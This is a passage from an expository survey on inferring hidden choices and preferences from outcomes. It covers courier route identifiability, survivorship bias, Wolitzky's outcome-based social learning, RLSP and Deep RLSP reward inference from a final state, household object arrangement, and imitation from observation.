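which is how much knowing the route would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the label, on average. If the observer computes some $Z$ from $Y$ without another look at the route, then

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;Y).$$

Clever processing can at best preserve the information in the labels.

### Working out the route from punctuality

Let $q$ be the probability that the courier takes the short cut. The on-time rate is then

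$$r = 0.9q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.3q.$$

If the courier is on time on 75% of mornings in the long run, $q$ must be 0.5. Every value of $q$ gives a different $r$, so $q$ is identifiable.

This depends on knowing the two success rates. If they are $a$ for the short cut and $b$ for the path, then $r = b + (a-b)q$, and an observer who knows only $r$ has one equation with three unknowns. An on-time rate of 0.75 fits $q = 0.5$ with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, but also $q = 0.25$ with rates of 0.9 and 0.7. If the two rates are equal, $q$ drops out of the equation, and even an observer who knows both rates learns nothing about the route.

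If the observer knows only that $a$ lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and $b$ between 0.55 and 0.65, an on-time rate of 0.75 puts $q$ somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and observing more mornings won't narrow this range. The labels can sometimes show that the assumed rates are wrong. For example, a long-run on-time rate of 0.95 is inconsistent with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, because no mixture of the two can exceed 0.9.

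The rates must also hold on the mornings when the courier chooses each route. An observer might time both routes and correctly find rates of 0.9 and 0.6 for someone who sets out on schedule. But if the courier takes the short cut only when already running late, it will succeed less often than the observer measured, and the formula will give the wrong $q$.

With a third route, knowing each route's on-time rate is no longer enough to work out how often the courier takes it. Suppose the courier can also go through a neighbour's garden, and then arrives on time with probability 0.75. An overall on-time rate of 0.75 now fits both a courier who always goes through the garden and one who divides the mornings equally between the bed and the path. Let each column of a matrix $M$ hold the outcome probabilities for one route, and let the vector $w$ hold the frequencies of the routes. The outcome frequencies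 are $Mw$, and they determine $w$ in every case exactly when the columns of $M$ are linearly independent. This requires at least as many kinds of outcome as routes, so a record of only success or failure can determine the frequencies of at most two routes. The possible routes outnumber the kinds of outcome by much more when one label covers a long series of choices, as it does for language models trained only on answers.

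Even when $q$ is identifiable, punctuality is only weak evidence of the route. At $q = 0.5$, the label's entropy is 0.811 bits. It is 0.469 bits on mornings when the courier takes the short cut and 0.971 bits on other mornings, an average of 0.720 bits. The label therefore provides about 0.09 bits of information about the route, while seeing the route provides 1 bit. An observer who learns that the parcel was on time should raise the probability of the short cut only from 50% to 60%.

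The cost shows up in the number of mornings the observer needs. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimate of $q$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / n}}{0.3},$$

and getting it down to 0.1 takes about 208 labels. With observed routes the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so 25 mornings are enough. The gap between the success rates matters a great deal here. If the rates were 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the observer would need 1,875 labels.

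If the flower bed was intact beforehand and nobody else could have trampled it, the observer can tell which route the agent took by looking at the bed, and no longer needs to know either success rate. The bed's condition is still only an outcome, but it differs between the two actions every time. Side effects that only one of the possible actions would leave are therefore worth recording, even if they have nothing to do with success.

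A learner can also benefit from an outcome without working out what produced it. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, whose rule for learning from visible choices appeared earlier, also includes simulations of two learners who each see the other's payoff but not the choice behind it. A learner experiments more after seeing a payoff well above what it expects from its own best option. The paper reports that this works better than learning alone when payoffs contain little noise, because a high payoff is then good evidence that a better option exists. When payoffs are very noisy, the other learner may just have been lucky, and the extra experiments can lose more than they gain.

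### When only the successes are visible

Sometimes the observer sees the choices, but the failures are missing. Suppose the courier's firm publishes the route of every on-time delivery and discards the records of late ones. The observer finds that 60% of the published routes go across the flower bed. It is tempting to conclude that the short cut is more reliable, but all of the following fit the record:

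| Mornings on which the courier takes the short cut | On-time rate by short cut | On-time rate by path | Short cut's share of on-time deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 60% |

If $s$ is the short cut's share of the successes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

The record determines the product on the right but not its two factors, which are how much more often the courier uses the short cut and how much better it works. Knowing the overall on-time rate could rule out the case where the short cut is worse, since the rate is 75% in the first two rows of the table and about 56% in the last, but it couldn't distinguish equal use from equal reliability. Knowing the routes of the late deliveries would distinguish them, because the short cut accounts for 20% of late deliveries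 if the courier uses both routes equally and 60% if the routes are equally reliable.

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, use Bayes' rule to show when successes alone are informative. In a representative sample, a feature is more common among successes than in the whole population exactly when success is more likely with the feature than without it. An observer who knows that the courier uses the two routes equally can infer from the short cut's 60% share of successes that it succeeds 1.5 times as often as the other route. The observer still can't tell whether the two success rates are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.6 and 0.4.

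The whole-population figure can be hard to find. Lifchits and colleagues consider whether college dropouts are more likely to found a billion-dollar company. One article they found gives a dropout rate of 33% for American students, or 57% if it includes everyone who hasn't finished after six years. The same article gives 43% for community colleges and 2% for Harvard. It isn't obvious which figure describes the people who start companies.

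The same researchers also tested whether people allow for the missing cases. They drew examples from five very successful startups, each with one founder who had graduated from college and one who had dropped out. One group saw only the graduates' names, another saw only the dropouts', and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout would found such a company, with a one-dollar bonus for picking a successful founder. Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. The analysis covered 1,317 people, all of whom had acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. The experimenters had selected the examples by education as well as by success, so the examples were no evidence about education and participants should have ignored them.

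Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found the same kind of neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because better-informed investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the outcomes that others see are more favourable. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that the neglect was strong even though participants knew exactly how the data arose.

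Missing failures make risky choices in particular look better than they are. Suppose cautious firms always earn 5, while risky firms earn 0 or 10 with equal probability, and firms that earn 0 close. Both strategies earn 5 on average, but among the firms still open, the risky ones earn 10 and the cautious ones 5. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued more generally that a practice unrelated to performance in the full population can appear to improve performance among the survivors if it makes results more variable.

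Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to Denrell during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought a founder would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

### Learning from the neighbours' harvests

In the courier example, one observer watches one courier with fixed habits. When people learn from each other, their conclusions affect what they do, which affects the outcomes others see later.

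Most economic models of such learning assume that people see each other's actions. A newcomer can then copy a randomly chosen predecessor and do as well as the average, so average welfare never falls. Economists call this the *improvement principle*. The principle fails if some actions are easier to see than others, as when an online shop displays purchases but not decisions to buy nothing. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) constructs a decision rule for this case, in which the newcomer corrects for the selection before imitating. Newcomers cannot imitate at all when their predecessors' actions are completely hidden.

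Wolitzky (2018), in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*, models how people learn from outcomes when the choices behind them are hidden, with maize farmers as the main example. A study in western Kenya found that a full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant gave the highest yield, but half a teaspoon gave the highest profit. It estimated that switching to half a teaspoon would raise farmers' net income by about a quarter. Wolitzky asks why farmers hadn't worked this out from their neighbours' harvests.

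In the model, new farmers keep joining a very large population, and each chooses once between two actions. The safe action, a full teaspoon, produces a successful crop with a known probability $\chi$, say 0.9. The risky action, half a teaspoon, succeeds with probability $\pi_1 = 0.8$ if it is effective on the local soil and $\pi_0 = 0.7$ if it isn't. No farmer knows which is true. A farmer's payoff is 1 for a successful crop and 0 for a failed one, minus the extra cost $c$ of the risky action if the farmer takes it. Here $c$ is negative, because using less fertiliser saves money. Wolitzky assumes that

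$$\pi_1 - c > \chi > \pi_0 - c,$$

so half a teaspoon is worth using only if it is effective. A saving worth 0.15 of a harvest would meet this condition.

Before choosing, each farmer sees whether the crops of $K$ randomly chosen earlier farmers succeeded, but not how much fertiliser they used or how much they earned. The farmers start out optimistic enough that they would use half a teaspoon without further evidence. They also know what share of the population would be using the fertiliser if it is effective ($x_1$) and if it isn't ($x_0$), but they don't know whether it is effective. Real farmers would be unlikely to know this much, but in the model learning can fail even with this knowledge.

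The overall success rate is

$$\sigma_\theta = x_\theta \pi_\theta + (1 - x_\theta)\chi,$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if half a teaspoon is effective and 0 if it isn't. This is the courier's formula with the adoption rate $x_\theta$ in place of $q$. The difficulty is that the farmers know neither the adoption rate nor the success rate of the risky action, and a good harvest may come from either action. A success is good news about half a teaspoon only if $\sigma_1 > \sigma_0$.

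An *outcome-improving* innovation can succeed more often than the established method. Suppose a new maize variety succeeds with probability 0.9 on suitable soil and 0.5 on unsuitable soil, against 0.6 for the traditional variety, and costs a little more. If everyone tries it at first, the success rates are 0.9 and 0.5. If everyone eventually makes the right choice, they are 0.9 and 0.6. Success is more common on suitable soil throughout, so people can always tell which kind of soil they have from a large enough sample of harvests. Wolitzky proves that, given enough time, the population gets as close as one likes to the right choice as $K$ grows.

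Using less fertiliser is a *cost-saving* innovation, meaning that it always succeeds less often than the established method but may be worth it for the money saved. If everyone starts with half a teaspoon, crops fail 20% of the time where that amount is effective and 30% where it isn't. If everyone made the right choice, crops would still fail 20% of the time where half a teaspoon is effective, but only 10% where it isn't, because farmers there would use the full teaspoon. A failed crop is therefore evidence against half a teaspoon being effective at the start, but would be evidence for it once everyone had chosen correctly.

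The population would have to pass through a point where the failure rates are equal to get from one situation to the other. Near that point the harvests carry almost no information, so new farmers rely on their initial belief and use half a teaspoon. This pushes the failure rates back towards 20% and 30%, so the population can never reach the other situation.

Larger samples don't help it across. While the failure rates still differ noticeably, a large sample reveals the truth, and farmers on unsuitable soil start switching to the full teaspoon. But this brings the two failure rates together and makes each harvest less informative. As $K$ grows, the population settles ever closer to the point where

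$$0.1(1-x_1) + 0.2x_1 = 0.1(1-x_0) + 0.3x_0,$$

which simplifies to $x_1 = 2x_0$. At best, every farmer uses half a teaspoon where it is effective, and half of them also use it where it isn't. Harvests then fail 20% of the time in both cases. With these numbers, learning from neighbours removes no more than half of the loss that farmers would suffer by always following their initial belief.

The loss depends on how distinctive the outcomes are. It becomes small if the established method never fails and the cheaper one almost always fails when ineffective but almost never when effective. Even then, people learn slowly. About 25% wrongly use the cheaper method if each sees five outcomes, and about 6% do if each sees fifty.

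In a maize-growing area, a pineapple harvest shows that the farmer planted pineapple. The absence of pineapples is less informative, because the soil may be unsuitable or the farmer may never have tried. If each newcomer sees only one neighbour's harvest, too few people plant pineapple on good soil. Seeing two or more harvests nearly eliminates this error, provided pineapple almost always grows on good soil and almost never on bad.

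Wolitzky suggests that the model could explain why cost-saving innovations are scarce in some fields. In a set of 2,128 cost-effectiveness comparisons from medical research, 72% of the innovations improved care at a higher cost, and only 1.6% saved money while lowering quality. He notes that this pattern has many other possible explanations. A more direct test would be whether farmers' choices follow the suitability of their soil more closely for outcome-improving innovations than for cost-saving ones, but he knew of no data that would allow this test.

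In the model, publishing test results at the outset may not be enough to help farmers learn, because it only changes their initial belief, and learning fails over a wide range of initial beliefs. Publishing how many farmers use half a teaspoon would work better. Even when the harvests are uninformative, twice as many farmers use it where it is effective, so the adoption rate shows whether it is effective. Farmers could also learn if they knew their neighbours' soil types and the innovation affected those types differently, because some mixtures of outcomes would then remain informative when others did not. If the differences between soils were hidden, farmers could still fail to learn.

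### When people can work out what their predecessors did

Private information has the opposite effect in a later paper, *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026), which studies people who act one at a time. Each person sees the outcomes of everyone before them, in order, and receives a private signal about the state of the world, such as advice from a personal doctor.

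Suppose first that nobody has a private signal. Each person chooses based only on earlier outcomes, which remain on record, so a newcomer can work out what every predecessor did. Each outcome is then evidence about a known action, and people eventually learn which action is right unless they start with exceptional beliefs. The same is true if private signals are very weak.

More precise signals make the predecessors' actions harder to predict. Danenberg and Wolitzky describe parents who see how many children fall ill but not how many are vaccinated, and one of their numerical examples fits this case. If a disease is highly infectious, 20% of vaccinated children and 90% of unvaccinated children fall ill. If it is less infectious, the figures are 10% and 80%. Vaccination is worthwhile only against the highly infectious disease, and private signals lead more parents to vaccinate when the disease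 is highly infectious. If 4/7 of them vaccinate in that case and 3/7 otherwise, half the children fall ill either way, so later parents learn nothing from the illness rate.

In this example, learning depends on how far a private signal can move the belief of someone who starts out undecided. If it can't move that belief outside the range from 5/14 to 9/14, the population learns the truth from any starting point. Stronger signals can leave learning permanently stuck. Just past the threshold, the long-run chance of choosing correctly can be as low as about 57%. It rises again as signals improve, because people then rely less on each other.

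Showing people each other's payoffs may not solve the problem. Suppose the right action succeeds with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4, whichever action is right. If people choose the right action equally often in both states of the world, successes are equally common in both. A newcomer sees that many people succeeded but can't tell what they did. With sufficiently precise private signals, the population can get stuck in this situation too.

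In the 2018 model, by contrast, good private information helps. It can bring the first farmers' choices so close to the right ones that the population never has to cross the point where harvests are uninformative. The results differ because farmers in the 2018 model see a random sample of harvests and don't know what the sampled farmers had seen before choosing, so they can't predict those farmers' choices even when private signals are weak. The 2026 result applies only where people have something close to a complete, ordered record of earlier outcomes.

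With such a record, more detailed outcomes usually help. Danenberg and Wolitzky show that learning succeeds in all but exceptional cases if outcomes can take more than two values, because learning stops only if every value is equally common in both states. But the extra detail helps only if it depends on the action or the state in some new way. If a child's symptoms depend only on whether the child has measles, other parents learn no more about vaccination or infectiousness from a full description of the symptoms than from the diagnosis.

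## Inferring what someone wanted from a single final state

An observer can learn about many of someone's choices from the whole final state, but learns little about them from a single bit recording success or failure. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, describe walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would take care not to knock it over, even if they had never seen one and nobody had warned them. They can see that it took a lot of effort to build, and that someone would only make that effort if they cared about the result.

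Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route runs over a vase. She hasn't told the robot to avoid the vase, but she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't mind breaking it. People easily forget to mention such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them.

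### Summing over the unseen pasts

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a demonstrator whose actions and earlier states are all hidden. The robot arrives at step 0 and sees only the state $s_0$. Alice started $T$ steps earlier, in $s_{-T}$. Her reward in each state is again a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top \phi(s)$, and one of the features here is the number of broken vases. She follows the exponential formula for noisily rational choice, with $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, so a trajectory has probability

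$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} e^{Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)}\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $Q_t$ and $V_t$ depend on $t$ because the number of remaining steps does. The robot doesn't know which trajectory occurred, so the probability of what it sees, $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, is the sum of $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ over all the trajectories that end in $s_0$. The robot looks for the $\theta$ that makes this sum largest, by repeatedly moving $\theta$ along the gradient of its logarithm. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

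$$\nabla_\theta \log p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} \frac{p(\tau \mid \theta)}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

For each possible past, the robot computes the usual inverse reinforcement learning gradient as if it had watched that past. It then averages these gradients, weighting each by the probability of its past given $s_0$ and the current guess at $\theta$.

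Within a single trajectory, only Alice's choices depend on $\theta$. Let $F_t(s)$ be the feature totals she can expect from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards. Differentiating $V_t$ with respect to $\theta$ gives exactly $F_t$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( \phi(s_t) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_t(s_t) \Big).$$

Each term is the difference between what Alice could expect after choosing $a_t$ and what she could expect before choosing. The formula averages over the possible next states instead of using the one that occurred, so Alice gets no credit or blame for luck. In a deterministic environment, the sum reduces to the feature totals for the whole trajectory minus the feature totals expected at the start.

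The number of possible pasts grows very fast with their length. With four actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 steps. Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by working forwards through time. At each step they update every state's probability and the probability-weighted sum of the gradients of all trajectories that lead to it. At step 0, they divide the sum for $s_0$ by $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ to get the gradient. The method still has to list every state, so it only works in small environments.

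### The vase in numbers

Suppose Alice makes one trip to a door. Walking straight over the vase gets her there one step sooner, which is worth 1 to her, and $\theta$ is the reward she attaches to a broken vase. The vase survives with probability

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1+\theta}}.$$

The probability that Alice leaves no broken vase is 27% if she is indifferent to breakages ($\theta = 0$), 88% if she dislikes them ($\theta = -3$) and 2% if she enjoys them ($\theta = 3$). Every past that fits the observation contains 0 broken vases, while an indifferent Alice would break 0.73 on average. The gradient at $\theta = 0$ is therefore $0 - 0.73 = -0.73$, so the robot lowers $\theta$.

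Gradient ascent would keep lowering $\theta$ forever, because the gradient stays negative however low $\theta$ gets. Shah and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian prior over the weights. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate settles at about $-0.6$, and with standard deviation 2 it settles at about $-1.5$. One intact vase is thus much better evidence of the direction of Alice's preference than of its strength. More trips would give better evidence of the strength. If Alice had made five such trips and chosen afresh each time, the estimate under the narrower prior would be about $-1.7$.

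The room also has carpets, which look the same whether or not Alice has walked on them. The gradient for the carpet reward weight is the average number of carpet steps in the pasts that fit $s_0$, minus the average under the current policy. If crossing a carpet is unrelated to leaving the vase intact, the two averages are equal and the robot learns nothing about carpets.

### Results in the test environments

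Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In each one they gave the robot a specified reward, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, which usually ignored something that mattered to Alice. The robot then acted on the combination

$$\theta_{\text{robot}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{spec}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ is the inferred reward and $\mu$ sets the balance. They compared this with a robot that followed the specified reward alone, one that also paid a penalty for any change in the features of $s_0$, and one that used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been had the robot done nothing. They tuned the balance for all the methods, so the results show what each can do with a well-chosen weight. In these tests the robot knew Alice's starting state.

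| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
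| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second environment, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that is penalised for change breaks the train immediately, because this stops the train from moving. RLSP assigns no weight to the train's position, which changes on its own, and a negative weight to breaking the train.

The apple world has three trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere. RLSP infers that apples belong in the basket, so the robot continues harvesting. The penalties can only discourage changes, so neither gives the robot a reason to pick an apple.

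In the battery environment, the train stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. Alice started with two batteries and has one left. In the easy version the specified reward includes keeping the train running, and in the hard version it covers only reaching the door. With RLSP, the robot delivers the battery in both. RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because disliking them and wanting the train to run would have produced almost the same behaviour. The mistake does no harm here, but it could if the robot used this reward in a house without a train.

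### The distant vase

In the last environment, the vase is far from Alice's route to her goal but on the robot's. RLSP gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks over the vase. The formula above shows why. If breaking the vase had required a detour that lowered Alice's reward by 10, an indifferent Alice would have left it intact with probability 0.99995. The gradient is then about $-0.00005$, so the intact vase is practically no evidence that she cares about it.

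Shah and colleagues list this as a limitation, whereas a follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), treats learning nothing as the correct result. It is correct as an inference about Alice, but a robot that does whatever it has no evidence against will still break the vase. The two cruder penalties prevent this without knowing anything about her.

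When the robot doesn't know where Alice started and treats every state as an equally likely start, it avoids breaking the distant vase. Some of the journeys it now considers begin at the purple door, and the shortest route from there would have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues say that the uncertainty keeps the robot from overfitting to the few pasts that fit a known start. This explains the carpets well. With a known start, RLSP gives them a small positive weight because the routes that avoid the vase usually cross them, and with an unknown start this weight almost disappears. With the distant vase, though, the robot gets the right answer by considering journeys that Alice didn't make.

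When the robot doesn't know the starting state, most of its other inferences become a little weaker. In the first room, it infers a smaller penalty for broken vases, because Alice had no chance to break one on many of the journeys it imagines. It also infers a smaller reward for apples in the basket, because one or two of them may have been there at the start. The robot still behaves well in both cases.

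### What the robot has to know already

The robot can infer this much from a single state only because it already knows a great deal. It needs to know the environment's dynamics to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that didn't know about snow might see a white garden and infer that its owner wanted it white.

The method also needs suitable features. If the reward could be any function of the state, the best explanation of $s_0$ might be a reward of 1 for $s_0$ and 0 for every other state. That reward fits the observation perfectly but is useless as soon as anything changes. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and included the number of broken vases as one that might matter.

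The time span $T$ is a third input. If the robot assumes that Alice took only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them and it learns little. If it assumes too long a span, it still infers correctly what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much. In the battery world, if the robot assumes 100 steps, the only explanation is that Alice waited until the 98th step to use the battery, and hardly any reward function fits that behaviour. In these tests, a wrong $T$ at worst left the robot acting much as it would have on the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside grid worlds, where people follow long plans and an observer may see only part of one.

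Finally, Alice must have been able to affect what the robot sees. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer this preference. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his messy room, so the mess shows little about how clean he would like it to be. Most rooms are also shared, and the algorithm would treat a compromise between the occupants as one person's wish.

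### Why the inferred reward favours doing nothing

The algorithm chooses a $\theta$ under which Alice was likely to end up in $s_0$, so the resulting reward will very probably be as high in $s_0$ as in any other state. If a robot starts in $s_0$ and is allowed to do nothing, it can keep collecting that reward by staying there. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

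This is why the experiments add a specified reward, but the two rewards conflict, because Alice gives the robot instructions when she wants something to change, while the reward inferred from her past favours leaving things as they are. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior for $\theta$ on the specified reward, which performed about as well as adding the two. This method looks more principled, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that what Alice did before resembles what she now asks for.

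They suggest splitting the inferred reward into Alice's own task, such as reaching the black door, and background conditions, such as not breaking vases, and giving the robot only the background conditions. It might be possible to separate the two by comparing people who have different tasks but share the same background conditions. Even when the robot can infer a task, as with the apples, it isn't clear that it should carry it out, since it might do so instead of the job Alice gave it. Shah argues in the dissertation that a state is best suited to showing what should stay unchanged, which is also what people are most likely to leave out of their instructions. The robot in the dissertation treats the inferred reward as an initial belief and revises it as it interacts with the person.

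### Sampling the past backwards

Lindner and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements, where nobody can list the states. Their version, Deep RLSP, samples likely pasts by starting from $s_0$ and working backwards. One neural network, the *inverse policy*, proposes the action that led to the present state, and another, the *inverse dynamics model*, proposes the state before that action. Repeating this gives a trajectory that ends in $s_0$. The algorithm then simulates the current policy forwards from the start of that trajectory and uses the difference in features as its gradient:

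$$\nabla_\theta \log p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward simulations but can't break in the backward ones, so the weight on broken vases falls.

A third network, trained on states from mostly random behaviour, encodes each state as 30 numbers, which serve as the features. The reward remains a weighted sum of these features, because one state contains too little information to show which features matter. The forward dynamics still come from a simulator. Lindner and colleagues tried learning them too, but the resulting rewards and policies didn't work in the real environment.

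Deep RLSP with the hand-made features matched the exact method in all the grid worlds. For the simulated robots, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, took a single state from its behaviour, and measured how much of the true reward Deep RLSP could earn after seeing only that state. They compared it with a simple rule that rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed state, and with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator. GAIL also received the action and the next state.

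| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance rule | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| "Cheetah" running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| "Cheetah" running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| "Hopper" moving forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The returns in every column except the first are averages over three runs. The average return for the pendulum has a standard error of 299, which is what one success and two failures would produce. With ten states instead of one, Deep RLSP reached returns of 6,917 and 7,917 on the two running tasks and 2,998 on the hopper.

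The resemblance rule beats Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks without simulating the past. The recorded states include joint speeds, so a single state of a running cheetah shows that it is running, and a robot can do well by keeping its features close to that state's. These tasks are therefore weak evidence that reconstructing the past helps.

Better evidence comes from a skill in which the cheetah balances on its front leg while moving slowly forwards. Deep RLSP learned a recognisable but unsteady version from one state, while the resemblance rule produced nothing that looked like balancing. A jumping skill needed about 50 states, probably because one state in mid-air doesn't reveal the rest of the jump. Lindner and colleagues judged both skills by watching videos, after a numerical measure they tried proved inconclusive.

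Training a policy much longer on the learned rewards made these skills worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall or flip over. The inverse models also limited the method because their errors accumulated, so simulating 30 steps of the past gave worse results than simulating 10.

### Snapshots taken partway

RLSP assumes that the robot arrives just as Alice finishes. A kitchen covered in flour would then suggest that she likes flour on the worktop, when she may be halfway through baking. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop both this assumption and the fixed time span, to which they call RLSP highly sensitive. They assume that the agent is heading for one goal $g$ and that the snapshot $x$ is equally likely to come from any moment of the journey. A path of $|\tau|$ states that passes through $x$ then produces this snapshot with probability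 $1/|\tau|$, and

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\tau \text{ through } x} \frac{p(\tau \mid g)}{|\tau|}.$$

Long, wandering paths count for less, and $p(\tau \mid g)$ includes a prior over starting points. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed $x$, so it needed over 300,000 simulations per goal in a 7-by-7 grid. Chandra and colleagues get comparable results from 10 simulations by tracing paths backwards and forwards from $x$, much as graphics software traces light backwards from the camera.

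In one test, a fire alarm interrupts an agent spelling a word with letter blocks, and the observer has to guess the word and which blocks the agent touched. The algorithm's answers correlated strongly with those of 200 people across this and two other kinds of puzzle. This supports the algorithm as a model of how people guess, though both could make the same mistakes. The algorithm also needs a list of possible goals to check one by one, whereas RLSP can weigh several concerns at once.

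Other evidence about the past can supplement the final state. *VeriScene* (2026) reconstructs events at a crime scene from photographs of the aftermath and two or three witness statements, at least one of which is partly unreliable. It does not infer preferences. If a contradiction remains, the system reports the conflicting items and leaves the judgement to a person.

### Reading preferences from a room

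Household robots are an obvious use for these ideas. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange six sets of objects each, in places such as a fridge or a pantry. They then removed some objects and tested whether a model could put them where the person had. A model that used only the objects still in place was right 37% of the time. One that also used the person's earlier arrangements was right 59% of the time, but it used the language model GPT-4 and the first did not. Among models that used GPT-4, one given a single earlier arrangement scored 44%, and one given both the current scene and the earlier arrangements scored 53%.

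A single arrangement is not enough to show what someone wanted, partly because people are flexible. A person might put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. When the shelves were identical, people cared more about which objects went together than about which shelf held them, so a robot that treated every position as a preference would infer preferences the person didn't have.

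This is the problem of choosing features again. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) proposes four for household objects: whether an object suits its place, whether things in frequent use are within reach, whether things used together are kept together, and whether other people would expect to find them there. As in RLSP, the reward is a weighted sum of feature scores, but the researchers measured people's priorities with a questionnaire, which 63 people answered after arranging virtual rooms. The rooms alone might not have been enough to infer those priorities, because mugs beside a kettle, for example, are both within reach and next to something used with them.

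Preferences about the order of chores may not show in the final state, because a kitchen can look the same whichever job came first. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, therefore give their models three demonstrations of a person's behaviour. Even then, inferring the preference is often the hard part. For rules such as where to store food, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were on average 0.16 edits from the correct plan when the researchers stated the rule, and 4.28 edits away when the model had to infer it from video. For preferences about order, the figures were 10.2 and 12.6, so most of the error remained even when the researchers stated the preference.

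## Imitating from states when the actions are missing

A recording of every state in an attempt shows the order of events as well as the final result, and gives the learner an outcome to reproduce at every step instead of only at the end. *Imitation from observation* means imitating from such recordings, which contain the demonstrator's states but not its actions. Most videos of people doing things are recordings of this kind.

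Seeing the demonstrator's whole sequence of states, rather than only the last one, can save a lot of searching. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) considers an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent picks one of two branches in every state and only one of the ends is good. With 20 levels, there are 524,288 ends. A learner that has only its own rewards needs a number of attempts that grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of levels. A picture of the good end would hardly help if the states gave no clue to their place in the tree, since the learner would still need about 260,000 attempts on average to find it. A learner with the demonstrator's whole sequence of states can work out every choice in at most 19 attempts. At each level it tries one branch, and if the next state isn't the demonstrator's, the other branch must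 be right.

The learner still has to find out which action leads from each state to the next.

### Inferring the actions from practice

An *inverse dynamics model* gives the probability of each action, given the states before and after it. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, have the learner build one from its own practice. Their method, BCO, has four steps:

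1. The learner acts at random and records each action with the states before and after it.
2. It fits a model $p_\theta(a \mid s, s')$ that makes these actions as probable as possible.
3. It applies the model to each pair of successive states in the demonstration, and takes the most probable action to be the demonstrator's.
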